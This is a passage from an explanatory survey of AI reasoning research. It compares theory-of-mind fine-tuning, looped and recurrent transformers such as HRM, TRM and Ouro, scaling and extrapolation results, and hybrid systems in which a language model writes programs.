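Reversing a detail, such as changing "like" to "dislike", changes the correct answer, so a model that had learned only surface clues should do badly. The models trained to reason lost 8 points on OpenToM and 5 on ToMATO, while those trained on answers alone lost 17 and 14. This is good evidence that training models to reason taught them more than surface clues.

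The improvement carried over less well to a different test, ToMATO. Training on OpenToM added only 3 points there, whereas training on ToMATO itself added more than 20. An earlier study, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), also concluded that a small model's gains from reinforcement learning did not generalise.

Using the same 7-billion-parameter model, Zhong and colleagues' method scored 89% on OpenToM, compared with 57% for AutoToM, but only their method involved training on OpenToM questions. A fairer comparison would use stories unfamiliar to both, including some, like the one with Ben at the window, where you can't reliably tell what someone saw from whether they were in the room.

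## Recurrent networks and program-writing systems

The belief-tracking systems add an external record to a language model without changing the network. Other researchers respond to a limit in the standard design by changing the network so that it can repeat its computation, or by having it write a program for a computer to run.

### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the representation of every token, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. Easy and hard questions go through the same number of layers.

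Having a fixed number of layers can cause trouble when each step of a problem depends on the one before. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) uses a task in which the solver multiplies a running number by the next number in a list, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the divisor is 7, the starting number is 3 and the list is 2, 5, 4, the running number becomes 0, then 1, then 5. A network that completes one step per layer will run out of layers if the list is long enough.

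Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, argue from complexity theory that a transformer of fixed depth cannot, in a single pass, solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve in a reasonable time. A chain of thought gets around this limit because every token the model writes starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the results already written down. They nevertheless call chain of thought "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution". They object that one wrong step can make all the later steps wrong, and that models need a lot of training data to learn to write good steps.

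The limit is looser than it sounds, because a layer can sometimes combine many steps. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two points are connected in networks where points are up to 3^L links apart. Ten layers are enough for distances of up to 59,049 links. The limit also explains few of the failures on belief stories. Working out that Sam can see into a transparent bag takes one or two inferences, and GPT-4 had plenty of layers for that.

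### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gets more depth by reusing its layers. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compare an ordinary 20-layer model with looped versions of the same depth. One of them works like this:

1. Two opening layers turn the text into an internal representation.
2. A block of four layers updates that representation.
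3. The same block runs three more times, each time starting from its own last output combined with the output of the opening layers.
4. Two closing layers predict the next token.

The text passes through 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers, but the model stores only eight, plus a small connecting layer. It has about 41% of the parameters of the ordinary model and does almost the same amount of computation per token. A user can run the block more times than the developer did in training, which adds depth without adding parameters.

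### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang and colleagues' Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. It consists of two small transformers, one fast and one slow. The fast one updates its state several times, then the slow one updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats. After a few cycles, the network produces a complete answer. An outer loop sends the internal state back through the network for another round. During training, the network learns from its errors after every round.

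Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on about 1,000 examples each of very hard Sudoku puzzles, large mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles. On the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaced HRM's two transformers with one two-layer network. TRM got better results than HRM with about a quarter of the parameters.

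| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 27M | 21.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27M | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 7M | 44.6% | 7.8% | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM without attention | 5M to 19M | 29.6% | 2.4% | 87.4% | 0% |

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* suggests that HRM's outer loop contributed much more to the doubled ARC-AGI-1 score in the first two rows than its two-speed design did. ARC Prize put a plain transformer of the same size into HRM's training procedure, including the outer loop, and it scored within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Compared with a single round of the outer loop, allowing two rounds raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it.

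Most of that benefit came during training. Networks trained with many rounds did over 15 points better even when they had only one round to answer. So the loop seems to help mainly by improving what the network learns, and less by giving it extra computation on a new puzzle.

ARC Prize also ran HRM on its hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The drop on ARC-AGI-1, from 40.3% on the public puzzles, is on the high side of normal variation between the two sets, but a network that had only memorised the public set would probably have scored much lower.

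### What the puzzle networks learn

TRM keeps the question, its current answer and a scratchpad in memory. It updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer once, and it does this three times per round. Its network has two layers, so each round uses 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers of computation, or 672 over the maximum of 16 rounds.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a four-layer network with fewer repetitions, which kept the computation about the same. It scored 79.5% on Sudoku, compared with 87.4% for the two-layer network. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted, learning details of the 1,000 training puzzles that did not carry over to new ones. That explanation would not apply to a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

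The comparison with language models is not entirely fair. A language model has to work out a puzzle's rule from the example pairs in its prompt. HRM is given only the unsolved grid and an identification number for the puzzle, whose meaning it has already learned by training on that puzzle's example pairs and hundreds of rotated and recoloured copies. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, so most of its ability came from practice on the puzzles in the test. This training is legitimate because HRM did not see the answers it had to produce, but it means that HRM cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training.

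TRM depends just as heavily on the identification numbers. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a published version that scored 40% on the public puzzles. It scored zero when given the wrong numbers. The 40% score also relied on a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, and a single attempt scored 29.25%.

Roye-Azar and colleagues found little sign of long reasoning either. TRM scored 38.25% after the first of four recursion steps and 40.5% after the last, and running six steps made no difference. Repetition helps more on Sudoku, where an HRM trained with at most eight rounds kept improving when it ran for 16. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a 2026 analysis of networks for grid puzzles, likewise found that HRM and two other repeating designs corrected more cells with each step, while a plain transformer did not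 improve.

These networks are therefore good evidence that repetition can replace parameters on a narrow task with little data. They are much weaker evidence about general models, because the best Sudoku version of TRM scored zero on mazes and none of these networks can read a question in English. A language model with loops is a closer test of whether repetition helps general models.

### Ouro and the cost of looping

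*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of looped language models from ByteDance and several universities. The researchers trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. Both models run their whole stack of layers four times, and a small added component estimates when a token needs fewer loops. Training with eight loops was unstable, so the researchers cut the number to four partway through.

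The table compares the base models with ordinary Qwen3 base models about three times as large. MMLU mainly tests knowledge, BBH tests reasoning, and the last two benchmarks test mathematics.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| BBH | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |

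Ouro does relatively better on reasoning than on knowledge. In smaller controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without looping, but that looping made them better at combining facts.

Ouro saves memory but not computation when it answers. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, which is more than Qwen3 4B needs. Ouro took less computation to train, because Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Counting the early stage with eight loops, Ouro 1.4B used roughly 40% of Qwen3 4B's training compute. The comparison isn't clear evidence for looping, because the two companies used different data and Ouro's later training concentrated on mathematics and code. Ouro's advantage also shrinks after reasoning training. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics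 competition, the reasoning version of Ouro 2.6B scored 50.3% and Qwen3 8B scored 66.7%.

Schwethelm and colleagues removed these differences by training 116 small models on the same data with matched computation. They summarise the results by counting a model's effective parameters as

N_once + r^φ · N_rec,

where N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block and r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, the extra runs would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, so four runs are worth about 4^0.46, or 1.9, different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

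At equal compute, looping made these models worse at predicting text. A pair of models trained with about 20 times as much compute showed the same gap. A better connection between loops reduced the penalty, raising φ to 0.65. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that plain looped models do worse than ordinary ones at equal compute. Its looped models did better than ordinary ones only when they also used a mixture of experts, a design that activates a fraction of the parameters for each token. Models with a mixture of experts and no loops did best.

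The evidence conflicts on whether looping layers improves reasoning, as distinct from text prediction, more than adding new layers does. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that depth from looping improved performance on simple reasoning tasks 1.19 times as much as depth from new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematics problems or simple reasoning tasks, perhaps because their models were too small to do well on either. Looping has a clearer advantage when memory is limited. *Parcae* (2026) held the number of parameters fixed and found that the best use of a growing compute budget was to increase the loops and the training data together.

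### Beyond the training examples

Ouro's scores come from standard benchmarks, so they don't show whether looping makes a model more robust. Other experiments check this directly by training small networks on short problems and then testing them on longer ones.

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested looped and ordinary transformers on adding binary numbers longer than those in training. Ordinary transformers, including one with 60 layers, failed when the numbers were only slightly longer. The best looped networks stayed accurate on much longer numbers, but others with the same design and data did not. Looping made it possible to learn a general method, but whether a network learned it depended partly on chance. The standard deviation of accuracy between training runs was about 0.1 for looped networks and under 0.01 for ordinary ones.

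Even a network that has learned a good method can give wrong answers if it runs for too long. Yang and colleagues trained a simplified looped transformer to decide which points in a graph are connected, using chains of four points and three loops. With six loops, the trained network made no errors on chains of 16 points. With fewer loops it missed some connections, and with more it reported connections that did not exist.

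They were able to derive the reason mathematically. Three loops were not quite enough to solve the training examples, so the network learned to hedge by blending its answer slightly with the assumption that every point is equally connected to every other. Each extra loop compounds that blend. After t loops, the part of the output that depends on the actual connections has the strength

γ^((3^t − 1)/2),

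where γ is slightly less than 1. Suppose its strength is 99% after three loops. It will then be 75% after six, 43% after seven and 8% after eight, by which point nearly everything looks connected. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range that works. Yang and colleagues left out several parts of a real transformer to make the calculation possible, so the formula won't carry over exactly to a model like Ouro.

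Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in less simplified networks. Their main task gives a starting item and a list of relations to follow, as in finding the city where a person's mother's employer is based. They trained the networks on up to 11 steps. One design kept the current item in a fixed place and marked each relation as ready or used. At step 14, it still found the correct item 94% of the time. When the researchers replaced the "ready" signal with the "used" one, accuracy fell to 9%, and adding the "ready" signal back restored it to 94%. The network had evidently learned a procedure that worked for more steps than it was trained on.

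On much longer chains, however, the signals degraded and the network rarely corrected its mistakes, so errors built up much as they do in a long chain of thought. Liang and colleagues also found that looped networks sometimes solve longer problems with a shortcut, exploiting a pattern in the task instead of working through every step.

Written steps had similar limits in Valle and Reid's tiny bracket-matching networks. But when one network had to learn both tasks, written steps raised its accuracy on the path task from 63% to 99% at depths between those in training.

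### Letting a program do the reasoning

In a hybrid system, the language model only has to turn the question into a form that a program can solve, and the program doesn't become less accurate after a thousand steps.

In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) built an early program-writing system for unfamiliar planning problems. They asked people and GPT-3 for plans to reach everyday and unusual goals, such as getting a sofa onto a roof, then banned the words people had used most. Independent raters judged that both did worse under the ban, but GPT-3's plans declined more.

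The hybrid worked on the simpler problem of stacking household objects in a given order. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on code, translated the goal and the starting position into a formal planning language, and an ordinary search program found the moves. The researchers then added one or four unusual objects to each goal. The hybrid did better at every level than a language model alone, which solved none of the problems with four added objects.

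This shows that the hybrid was more accurate, but not that it was more robust. Both systems got worse as the goals became more complicated, and the difference between their declines was not statistically significant. The language model's accuracy had reached zero, so it had no room to fall further. The hybrid used Codex, while the language model tested alone was GPT-Neo, so part of the hybrid's advantage may come from Codex. Collins and colleagues suggest that the hybrid's translation step is less reliable on unfamiliar goals.

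Translation is also the weak point in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026). Kutakh gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand pairs of original and altered problems from GSM-Symbolic, which puts new names and numbers into problem templates. The model answered with a chain of thought, a single program, or a program that it wrote and ran one step at a time.

| Method | Original | Altered | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
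|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Step-by-step program | 96.4% | 95.0% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Programs did not help and may have hurt performance slightly. The differences between methods could be due to chance (p = 0.096), and the thousand pairs came from only about 100 underlying problems. One of these problems seems to account for about half of the gap between chain of thought and the single program. In it, Allan buys 60 cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", but it is unclear whether "the number of cannolis" means the 40 he already had, the 60 he bought or the total of 100. The programs may have failed on this problem because the model interpreted the phrase differently.

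Another problem asks how long Mike spends writing to his three remaining pen pals. He writes each of them two five-page letters a week, at six minutes a page, which takes three hours. The step-by-step method answered six hours every time on the original problem. It presumably did the arithmetic correctly but seems to have counted the letters Mike receives as well as those he sends.

Programs help much more when the calculation is the hard part. In earlier experiments that Kutakh cites, replacing the numbers in school problems with very large ones cut accuracy by about 70% for chain of thought and 14% for programs. Adding irrelevant information hurt programs more than chain of thought, cutting accuracy by 41% to 44% compared with 32% to 39%. The result with large numbers fits the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, where GPT-4 did about as well as people once it could use a program to count.

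Programs have a further advantage on ARC puzzles, because a system can run each one on the example pairs and discard those that give the wrong grids. Word problems come with no such examples, so running a program doesn't reveal whether it is based on a misreading. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that SOAR, which writes programs for ARC puzzles and then trains its language model on its own attempts, solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1. That is more than TRM's 45%, but the two systems used very different amounts of computation and prior training.

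### Do models need a new design?

Wang and colleagues want reasoning to happen inside the network, without being put into language, and they present HRM as a step towards general-purpose reasoning systems. Collins and colleagues would keep the language model but give the reasoning to a separate symbolic program, because they doubt that learning the patterns of language is enough to learn to think. Gary Marcus asks how robust GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is. His question is about what the system does, and the answer could be the same under any design.

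Zhu and colleagues take a middle position, keeping the transformer and its usual training on text but scaling the number of loops alongside parameters and data. Other results give less reason to change the design. Redhardt, Akram and Schug showed that ordinary networks can learn to combine familiar parts in new ways if the training data cover enough combinations, and in the experiments on logic proofs, training worked at every depth tested.

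The fixed-depth argument is correct about a single pass, but it is a weaker reason to replace the transformer now that models write thousands of tokens before they answer. On the running-sum task, DeepSeek-R1 got much further than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture but did not write out its reasoning. HRM's results are also evidence against the strong claim for a new architecture, since a plain transformer trained the same way did nearly as well.

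Another design may still be better than the current one. Chains of thought are slow and use a lot of compute, and looped networks have applied simple procedures further beyond their training than ordinary networks of similar depth. Testing whether that advantage extends to language would require training looped and ordinary models on the same text with the same compute, making them large enough to reason well, and comparing them on both the original and altered problems.
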